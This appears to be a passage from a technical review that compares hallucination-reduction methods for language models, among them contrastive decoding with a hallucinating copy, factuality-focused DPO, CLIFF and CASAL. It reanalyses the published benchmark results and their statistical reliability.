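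The odd-one-out problem hardly affects the contrastive results, because those papers score each answer separately, without showing the model the other options. The surface differences do affect them, because a change in preferred style directly changes each answer's score. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that contributed most to these differences, leaving 476 of 790. On this smaller set, the six features barely beat chance, with an AUC of 0.53. Testing a trained copy on both sets would be an easy way to estimate how much of its gain comes from style.

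TruthfulQA's content also has problems. *BenchMarker* (2026) found that 47 per cent of the items it checked were available online, so newer models may have seen the answers in training. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that some reference answers are wrong or outdated. Such errors affect both the base model and the contrastive version, so they distort absolute scores more than the difference between the two. But they still make a gain of a few points on a recent model harder to interpret.

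### Whether the FActScore gain exceeds chance

Biographies are a better test of free writing, but the gain on them is small. Induce-then-contrast decoding raised the FActScore from 63.8 to 66.3, and Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval. The model responded to 500 prompts with only about 188 biographies without the contrast and 180 with it.

Whether the 2.5-point difference exceeds chance depends on how much scores vary between biographies and whether the same people's biographies score high under both methods. The table gives the approximate half-width, in points, of the 95 per cent interval for the difference under different assumptions.

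| Standard deviation between biographies | Different people | Same people, correlation 0.5 | Same people, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 2.8 |

The gain is statistically significant only where the half-width of the confidence interval is below 2.5. The standard deviation is likely to be 20 or more, because the prompts include both famous and obscure people. If so, the gain is significant only if people's scores under the two methods are strongly correlated, and the published averages don't show whether they are. GPT-4's comparison of the biographies gives some support for a real gain. Excluding ties, it recorded 32 wins and 17 losses, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time.

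Min and colleagues found that FActScore usually ranked systems in the same order when they recalculated it on random subsets of the data. This supports trusting large differences between models, but doesn't establish that a gap of 2.5 points is reliable. The automated checker also makes errors. In a small test on questions about research papers, it gave a score of 73.6, while human checkers gave 66.2. Such errors cancel out in a comparison of the two methods only if they affect both equally, which they would not if they depended on writing style.

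Refusals also make the scores harder to compare, because they change whose biographies are scored. Llama-2-13B-Chat answered 77.0 per cent of the prompts and scored 52.5, well below the 7B model's 63.8. The larger model isn't necessarily less accurate, since it may have tried to describe more of the obscure people. Zhang and colleagues' claim that the contrast lets the 7B model outperform the 70B one is weak for the same reason. The 70B model scored 64.4, but it answered 50.5 per cent of prompts, compared with 36.1 per cent for the contrastive version. Scoring only the people both models described would be fairer.

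*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found similar problems with VeriScore, another automated measure that checks text claim by claim. VeriScore credits supported claims even if they are irrelevant or repeated. Filtering out such claims lowered precision on biographies by 4 to 7 points for methods that write long responses, more than the gain from induce-then-contrast decoding. Checking claims against each person's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of those methods. The treatment of empty answers had an even larger effect on one method, whose precision on a set of general prompts rose from 10 to 78 per cent when the researchers excluded responses that contained no claims.

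### Controls that trained copies still need

Zhang and colleagues compared induce-then-contrast decoding with greedy decoding, so a reduction in sampling randomness can't explain their gains. No published study seems to have compared a trained hallucinating copy with a constant adjustment or with matched noise, though both controls are possible for text. For the constant, a program could average the difference between the two models' scores for each token over many unrelated questions, then add these fixed averages to the base model's scores on every question. If the gain survived, it would come from a general preference for words such as "no" and "not", because the averages contain nothing about the particular question. For the noise, the program could shuffle the differences among the plausible tokens at each step.

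The most informative control would be a copy trained on true answers with the same length and format as the false ones. If subtracting this copy helped as much as subtracting the hallucinating one, the false answers would not be the cause of the gain. Guo and colleagues came close to this control with the DHI setting that ignored the answer tokens. That setting kept most of the MC2 gain but less than half of the MC1 gain.

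There is little evidence on recent models. The image studies include Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, both from 2025, but only with damaged runs. For text, Zheng steered Qwen3-8B, also from 2025, with a pair of models that included one trained to hallucinate. That result is hard to interpret because two identical, untrained proxies produced an unexplained gain.

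## Comparison with preference and contrastive fine-tuning

Contrastive decoding leaves the base model's weights unchanged but requires a second model run for every token. Fine-tuning does the extra computation during training instead and leaves a single model that runs at normal speed. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the most common form of fine-tuning for factuality, uses the same kind of log-ratio as contrastive decoding.

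### The DPO loss

DPO trains on a prompt with two answers, one better than the other. For factuality, the better answer is the one with fewer errors. Write p for the base model's probability of a whole answer and m for its probability under the model in training, which starts as a copy of the base model. In the notation used so far, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(τ × [log(m(better)/p(better)) − log(m(worse)/p(worse))])

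- The first log-ratio measures how much training has raised the better answer's probability. It is zero at the start.
- The second log-ratio measures the same for the worse answer.
- Their difference, the gap, shows how far training has shifted the model towards the better answer.
- τ is the price of moving away from the base model (DPO papers write β). With a smaller τ, the gap has to be wider before the loss gets small.
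- σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns the result into a probability, which stands for the chance that a judge prefers the better answer. The loss approaches zero as this chance approaches one.

Each log-ratio multiplied by τ is an implicit reward, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the subtraction. Contrastive decoding takes the log-ratio of two fixed models as its reward and calculates the best next-token distribution from it. DPO instead starts from known preferences and adjusts the weights until the log-ratio fits them.

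DPO also compares whole answers, so it can make "Alexander" more likely in the telephone example because "Bell" follows, which the token-by-token subtraction can't do. But the strength of the change is fixed once training ends. Adjusting it afterwards would require running both the original and the trained model and scoring tokens by log p + s × (log m − log p), which brings back the extra computation of contrastive decoding.

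### Likelihood displacement

The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while the better answer becomes less probable. The table shows two invented outcomes of training on the Derrick Rose question with τ = 1.

| Outcome | One (true) | Two | Three | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Intended | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Displaced | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

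The last two losses are nearly equal, but in the displaced case greedy decoding answers "Three".

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They produced it in a minimal setting, with one prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. The probabilities below are averages over ten such prompts, before training and at the lowest point during it.

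| Model | Training preference | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

The displacement is harmless in the first row, where the probability moves to words with the same meaning, but in the other two rows some of it moves to words with the opposite meaning.

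The cause lies in how a model computes logits from its list of numbers for the text so far and a stored list for each token. Training on "No" over "Never" moves the model's list towards the stored list for "No" and away from the one for "Never". These two lists are similar, so much of the movement cancels, and what remains can point towards "Yes". For longer answers, the model's internal representations of the two texts matter as well. If G and B are the sums of those representations over the better and the worse answer, Razin and colleagues measure the similarity as

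score = G · B − ‖G‖²

Pairs with a high score contribute most to displacement. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent. Leaving out the high-scoring pairs prevented the drop more effectively than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss.

This matters for factuality because the obvious way to teach a birth year is to pair two biographies that are identical except for the year. The experiments covered agreement and refusal, so they don't establish how often displacement harms factual training. Anyone using DPO for facts can check for it by tracking the probabilities of the better answers during training, since the problem isn't visible in the loss.

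### DPO against DoLa and activation steering

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, compared DPO directly with two methods that act during generation. They built their preference pairs without human labels:

1. They sampled ten biographies for each of 296 people, and six answers to each of 900 questions about medical conditions, from Llama 1 with 7 billion weights.
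2. They scored every response for truthfulness. One version used FActScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. The other used the model's own confidence. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, the model answered it 20 times, and the share of the most common answer was the score.
3. They paired all responses to the same prompt and marked the higher-scoring one as better, which gives about 13,000 pairs per task.
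4. They fine-tuned 7-billion-weight Llama 1 and Llama 2 models on the responses and then applied DPO.

The test used 59 people and 50 conditions that were absent from the training pairs, so the models could not have learned the answers from those pairs. The alternatives were DoLa and inference-time intervention, which shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with true statements. Tian and colleagues applied both to the model after ordinary fine-tuning.

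| Method | Llama 1: true / false facts per biography | Biographies, % correct | Medical, % correct | Llama 2: true / false facts per biography | Biographies, % correct | Medical, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 13.8 / 12.2 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1 | 63.5 |
| DoLa | 11.8 / 3.8 | 75.4 | 57.6 | 13.4 / 5.8 | 69.6 | 69.0 |
| Inference-time intervention | 11.7 / 6.7 | 66.9 | 63.3 | 18.5 / 5.8 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
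| DPO, confidence pairs | 10.6 / 2.9 | 78.3 | 64.2 | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6 | 70.4 |
| DPO, Wikipedia pairs | 14.8 / 3.8 | 81.2 | 70.7 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5 | 78.3 |
| DPO, Wikipedia pairs, with DoLa | 12.4 / 2.0 | 86.4 | 76.7 | 16.2 / 2.7 | 86.5 | 79.4 |

DPO with Wikipedia pairs beat both alternatives in all four tests. It raised the number of true facts compared with ordinary fine-tuning, so the models did not become more accurate just by writing less. DPO with confidence pairs worked less well and reduced the number of true facts in biographies.

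Adding DoLa after DPO raised the percentage correct in three of four tests, which suggests that training and contrastive decoding correct partly different errors. But on Llama 1 biographies, the percentage rose while the number of true facts fell by 2.4 per biography, and on Llama 2 biographies the combination did worse than DPO alone.

The Wikipedia version trains on the same kind of score that the test uses, so it could have learned to raise the score without becoming more accurate. Human raters checked for this on the Llama 1 models and found that DPO raised accuracy from 58 to 85 per cent on biographies and from 66 to 84 per cent on medical questions. The improvement is therefore real, although the 18-point gain on medical questions is smaller than the 27 points measured with FActScore in the same check. The comparison with DoLa still favours DPO in one respect, because DPO trained on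 the tasks in the test and DoLa had no training. DPO also changed the style, and GPT-4 judged the tuned Llama 1 model less conversational in 77.5 per cent of 40 comparisons.

DPO's lead over DoLa on biographies was smaller when Tian and colleagues started from Llama-2-7B-Chat, the model used in most tests of induce-then-contrast decoding. Accuracy rose from 74.8 per cent to 80.2 with DoLa and 83.1 with DPO. On medical questions, accuracy fell from 63.6 per cent to 58.2 with DoLa but rose to 68.2 with DPO.

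### Why tuning on true biographies is a different test

Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on true text could replace their two-model method. They trained a model on 3,500 true biographies from Wikipedia. Its FActScore fell from 63.8 to 28.7, while the share of prompts it answered rose from 37.5 to 99.5 per cent.

The proposed explanation is behaviour cloning. Every training example is a full biography, so the model learns to write one whether or not it has any information about the person. The training text is true, but much of it may be new to the model, so imitating it trains the model to state details it has no information about.

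This experiment doesn't test preference training, because it has no worse answers to compare with the preferred ones. Its training neither penalises an invented date nor rewards leaving one out. Tian and colleagues drew both the better and the worse answer from a model's own samples, so their training favoured the more accurate of two answers the model would already give. Zhang and colleagues suggest DPO as a more suitable form of training.

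The size of the drop is also hard to interpret because the two scores cover different people. The untuned model described only about 188 of the 500 people, while the tuned model described 498. If accuracy had stayed at 63.8 per cent for the first group, the other 310 biographies would have had to average only 7.5 per cent to bring the overall score down to 28.7. That is low even for obscure people, so accuracy probably fell for the first group too.

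The starting model may explain part of this. The results table lists the tuned model under Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the hallucinating copy in the same paper started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B, which answers every prompt and scores 23.6. If the direct tuning also started from the pretrained model, it raised the score by five points.

### When the preferred answer is false

DPO increases hallucination if the preference data favours false answers. For example, people may prefer a confident, detailed reply that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to the single word "Canberra". *FLAME* (2024) therefore scores factuality separately from general quality. For prompts that call for facts, it adds preference pairs of the sampled responses with the highest and lowest factuality scores.

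Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use a simpler label. Their method, F-DPO, marks each answer as factual or hallucinated and makes two changes to DPO:

1. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, it swaps them.
2. If the better answer is factual and the worse one hallucinated, it subtracts a fixed margin k from the gap inside the loss.

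A pair's influence on training fades as its gap grows, and the margin delays this. With τ = 0.1, a common setting, a pair with a gap of 50 has less than 1 per cent of its maximum influence if there is no margin, but 99 per cent with a margin of k = 100, the paper's main setting. Pairs that differ in factuality therefore continue to affect training long after ordinary pairs have almost no effect.

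The training set has 45,000 pairs, some with hallucinations that a language model inserted into correct answers. GPT-4o-mini assigned the factuality labels and also judged the results on held-out prompts from the same data. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
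| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 |

Ordinary DPO increased hallucination in five of the seven models. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO in all seven. It also did better than the original model in all except Gemma-2-2B, although the paper describes this improvement as consistent.

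For most models, the margin contributed more than swapping. On Llama-3-8B, swapping alone reduced the rate from 29.0 to 26.0 per cent, the margin alone reduced it to 23.4, and both together reduced it to 15.4. On Gemma-2-9B, however, swapping alone gave the best result, 6.4 per cent. The margin-only figures for Qwen3-8B and Qwen2-7B are identical on all three measures, which may be a copying error.

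GPT-4o-mini both labelled the data and judged the outcome, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini accepts. Chaduvula and colleagues report a correlation of 0.8 between its scores and human ratings on a sample, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely. But scores can depend heavily on the judge, and no second judge model confirmed these.

Qwen2.5-14B's MC1 scores on TruthfulQA, which are calculated without a judge, support the same conclusion. On 500 questions, the model scored 50.0 before training, 47.2 with ordinary DPO and 58.5 with F-DPO. However, MC3 equals MC1 in every row of the paper's results. This would rarely happen under the usual definitions, so the scores may not be comparable with those in other papers.

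### Generated hallucinations as rejected answers

The kind of false text used to train a hallucinating copy can also serve as the worse answers in DPO. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) does this for summaries. It starts from a correct summary, replaces names and other entities with false ones, then paraphrases one or more sentences and adds unsupported information. The false summary is meant to resemble the original in style, so that the model learns to avoid the errors rather than a way of writing.

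For Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, the kind of false text made a clear difference to the paper's faithfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1. Replacing entities alone gave 0.71, below the 0.73 from ordinary fine-tuning on the correct summaries. Adding mild changes to the sentences raised the score to 0.77, but adding heavy changes instead left it at 0.71. Using three false summaries for each correct one didn't help, with scores of 0.73 or 0.74.

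| Size of Qwen2.5 model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 billion | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 3 billion | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 billion | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The advantage of DPO over ordinary fine-tuning disappears in models with 3 billion parameters. Lakara and colleagues conclude that preference training helps small models most. But the larger models were already close to the maximum score, so a harder test might still show a difference between the two methods.

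Their advice to keep the two summaries similar conflicts with the finding of Razin and colleagues that similar pairs cause displacement, where training can push probability to a third answer. But pairs that differ a lot can teach style, so the best amount of difference probably lies in between. That would fit the result that mild sentence changes beat entity swaps alone.

### Splitting preference data for contrastive decoding

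The closest thing to a matched test of DPO and a trained contrast comes from vision-language work. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on four sets of preference pairs in two ways. One was DPO. The other, decoupling contrastive decoding, never compares the two answers in a pair:

1. It makes two copies of the projection layer, which converts the image into a form the language model can use.
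2. It trains one copy on the better answers and the other on the worse answers, by ordinary fine-tuning. The rest of the model stays fixed.
3. During generation, it runs the model once with each copy and combines the scores as (1 + λ) × better − λ × worse.

This is induce-then-contrast decoding with a view of the image that induces hallucination instead of a hallucinating model. The loss contains no gap, so lowering the better answer's probability can't reduce the loss.

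The table shows the published results averaged over the four training sets. Higher scores are better except in the last row. The first four tests measure general ability, and the others concern hallucination or open-ended answers.

| Test | Original model | Noisy-image contrast | DPO | Decoupled, both halves | Decoupled, worse answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEED-Bench | 58.6 | 57.0 | 56.5 | 58.6 | 58.6 |
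| MMStar | 30.2 | 31.3 | 32.9 | 34.5 | 33.1 |
| MathVista | 27.9 | 27.0 | 27.2 | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| MMMU | 34.6 | 33.1 | 34.3 | 34.2 | 34.5 |
| HallusionBench | 39.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 39.9 | 40.0 |
| MM-Vet | 23.7 | 24.4 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 26.6 |
| POPE, adversarial, accuracy (%) | 83.5 | 80.9 | 79.1 | 83.5 | 83.5 |
| MMHal, responses with hallucinations (%) | 70 | 72 | 66 | 67 | 69 |

The decoupled method preserved general ability better than DPO on SEED-Bench, MMStar and MathVista, and the two were about equal on MMMU. On the hallucination benchmarks, DPO was slightly ahead on MMHal but well behind on HallusionBench and POPE.

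The POPE result needs a closer look, because accuracy counts invented and missed objects equally. Accuracy and F1 together determine how often each error occurred. With F1 as a fraction, the real objects found, as a percentage of all questions, are

found = F1 × (100 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

The rest of the 50 per cent are missed objects, and the remaining errors are invented ones.

| Training data | DPO: invented | DPO: missed | Decoupled: invented | Decoupled: missed |
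|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.6 | 11.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| RLHF-V | 1.3 | 20.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |
| BPO | 5.0 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 10.6 |
| RLAIF-V | 6.1 | 11.7 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| VLFeedback | 0.5 | 26.0 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

DPO produced fewer hallucinated objects than the decoupled method with all four training sets. With two of them, it almost eliminated hallucinated objects but missed many more real ones, which lowered its accuracy. The decoupled method never produced fewer hallucinated objects than the original model. Its POPE scores therefore show only that it avoided DPO's excessive tendency to miss real objects, and are not evidence that it reduced hallucination.

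Chen and colleagues attribute DPO's losses to likelihood displacement, but the difference in side effects could instead come from how many weights each method changed. The decoupled method changes only the projection layer, while the DPO runs followed another paper's training setup, which may change more of the model.

In the decoupled method, most of the gain came from the worse answers. With the BPO data, training on the better answers alone raised MM-Vet from 23.7 to 24.3, while training on the worse answers alone raised it to 29.4. The learned contrast also scored higher than contrasting with a noisy image (24.4) or a randomly chosen different image (25.1). This agrees with the earlier finding that contrasting with a trained copy works better than contrasting with a damaged run.

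### Contrastive fine-tuning for summaries

Contrastive fine-tuning teaches a model to separate correct from incorrect outputs without a reference model like the one in DPO. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, separate them by internal representation. For each article they take two faithful summaries, the reference and a version translated into German and back, together with a set of false ones. The model turns each summary into a list of numbers, and the loss for a faithful summary i with faithful partner j is

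loss = −log [exp(sim(i, j)) / (exp(sim(i, j)) + sum of exp(sim(i, k)) over the false summaries k)]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose two faithful summaries have a similarity of 0.9, and two false ones each have a similarity of 0.8 to the first faithful summary. The loss is then 1.03. If training lowers both 0.8 similarities to −0.2, the loss falls to 0.51. Cao and Wang add this loss to the ordinary one, which keeps training the model to write the reference summary.

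The CLIFF paper compares its contrastive fine-tuning method with unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of every token in a false summary. Most words in a false summary are correct, so unlikelihood training penalises many good tokens along with the few wrong ones. When both methods used the same false summaries, CLIFF scored higher than unlikelihood training on QuestEval, an automated measure of consistency with the article, in 12 of 14 comparisons on BART models and 11 of 14 on PEGASUS models.

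CLIFF's gains over ordinary fine-tuning look tiny on QuestEval. For example, BART's score on the one-sentence XSum summaries rises from 33.09 to 33.35. Human judges saw a clearer improvement on 100 XSum articles, rating 31 per cent of CLIFF's summaries more factual than the ordinary model's and 7 per cent less factual. On 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, the figures were 20 and 2 per cent.

These human results came from false summaries that the model had written itself with low confidence in a name or number. On XSum, this kind of error also gave better QuestEval scores than any other single kind. As with hallucinating copies, the errors a model makes itself seem to be the most useful, although the differences here were small.

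A contrastive loss can also act on probabilities, as in *BRIDO* (Lee, Goka and Ko, 2025). The method generates several summaries, ranks them, and penalises the model whenever a lower-ranked summary comes too close to a higher-ranked one in average log-probability. It ranks the summaries by their agreement with one another, on the assumption that invented details vary more than true ones. An earlier method ranked them by overlap with the reference summary, but Lee and colleagues found that the references were often unfaithful themselves, since news highlights can contain details missing from the article.

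The results depend on the measure. On CNN/DailyMail, the consistency score from a language-model judge rose from 4.42 for the original BART model to 4.55, while a measure based on questions and answers fell from 80.6 to 75.5. Agreement among candidates also doesn't protect against a misconception that most of them share.

### Training activation steering into the weights

CASAL uses a contrast between a model's own internal states to teach it when to abstain. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, train it in three steps:

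1. They sample ten answers to each question. If at least seven are correct, the question counts as known, and if at least seven are wrong, it counts as unknown.
2. At one chosen layer, they average the activations for each group and take the difference between the averages. For each unknown question, they add a multiple of this difference to its activation, in the direction away from the known group. For each known question, they move it the opposite way. The results are the targets.
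3. They train part of that one layer to produce the targets, by minimising the squared distance to them.

Ordinary activation steering shifts the model's activations every time it runs. After CASAL training, the weights produce that shift without an extra step. The training never computes next-token probabilities, so it needs only one layer instead of the whole model. Yang and colleagues estimate that it uses about one-thirtieth as much computation per token as low-rank fine-tuning. CASAL trained on 640 examples matched or beat DPO and ordinary fine-tuning trained on 12,800.

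The next table gives percentages for questions outside the training set. Wrong answers to unknown questions are the paper's hallucination rate.

| Method | TriviaQA, unknown: wrong answers | TriviaQA, known: refusals | TriviaQA, known: accuracy | PopQA, unknown: wrong answers | PopQA, known: refusals | PopQA, known: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.7 | 7.9 | 95.8 | 74.4 | 18.2 | 91.1 |
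| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.4 | 15.1 | 90.3 | 24.0 | 20.9 | 85.7 |
| DPO | 33.8 | 16.3 | 88.1 | 24.9 | 19.2 | 84.0 |
| CASAL | 32.4 | 11.7 | 90.1 | 23.4 | 19.1 | 84.3 |

All three kinds of training reduced wrong answers by similar amounts, so CASAL's main advantage is its efficiency. The models hallucinate less because they decline questions they can't answer, not because they gain missing facts. Declining is the right response when the model lacks a fact, but it doesn't help when the model has the fact and ranks a wrong answer above it.

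CASAL also seems to have lowered the share of known PopQA questions answered correctly, from about 75 to 68 per cent. This assumes that accuracy excludes refusals, which is evidently the case because the two figures add up to more than 100 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also trained on TriviaQA and tested on EntityQA. Wrong answers to unknown questions fell from 50.7 to 11.7 per cent. The size of this transfer is uncertain, however, because the starting values for hallucination and accuracy match those for TriviaQA to two decimal places, and another table in the paper gives a different starting accuracy for EntityQA. All the tests used short answers, so they don't show whether CASAL would make a biography more accurate.

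### What nobody has compared

No published study seems to compare induce-then-contrast decoding with DPO on the same text model, training data and test. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Tian and colleagues report a gain of 8.3 points on biographies with DPO, and Zhang and colleagues report 2.5 points with induce-then-contrast decoding. These gains can't be compared directly, because Tian and colleagues' test covered well-known people, while the model refused most of the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' test.

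A fair test would use one set of questions, each with a true and a false answer. DPO would use the pairs, and the hallucinating copy would be trained on the false answers alone. HaluEval has such pairs, but its false answers are much longer than the true ones, so a model trained with DPO could succeed by learning to give short answers. The true and false answers would need to match in length and style, and the results would need to include refusals.

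CASAL and CLIFF also have not been directly compared with a copy of the model trained to hallucinate. The table compares the approaches using what existing studies report.

| | Induce-then-contrast decoding | DPO for factuality | Decoupling contrastive decoding | CLIFF | CASAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 3,500 to 10,000 false texts | 13,000 to 45,000 pairs with automatic labels | pairs of better and worse answers about images | faithful and false summaries of each article | from 640 questions with known answers |
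| Training cost | one light fine-tuning run | scoring or labelling responses, then fine-tuning | two copies of one layer | fine-tuning with several summaries per article | ten sampled answers per question, then part of one layer |
| Run-time cost | a second model run per token | none | a second model run per token | none | none |
| Reversibility | immediate, with adjustable strength | requires the old weights or removal of an adapter | immediate for the contrast | requires the old weights | requires the old weights of one layer |
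| Main settings | λ, α and the copy's training | τ, the source of the labels and any margin | λ and the training of both copies | kind of false summary, weight of the added loss | layer, size of the shift, threshold for "known" |
| Side effects | also removes the copy's style, may increase caution | plainer style, possible displacement, more missed objects in images | little change in general ability | slight changes in how informative summaries are | more refusals and lower accuracy on some known questions |
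| Strength of evidence | large multiple-choice gains, small gain in free writing | human-checked gains on two tasks; F-DPO relies mainly on one judge | one 7B model, with no drop in invented objects on POPE | human ratings on 200 articles | several short-answer tests, none on long text |
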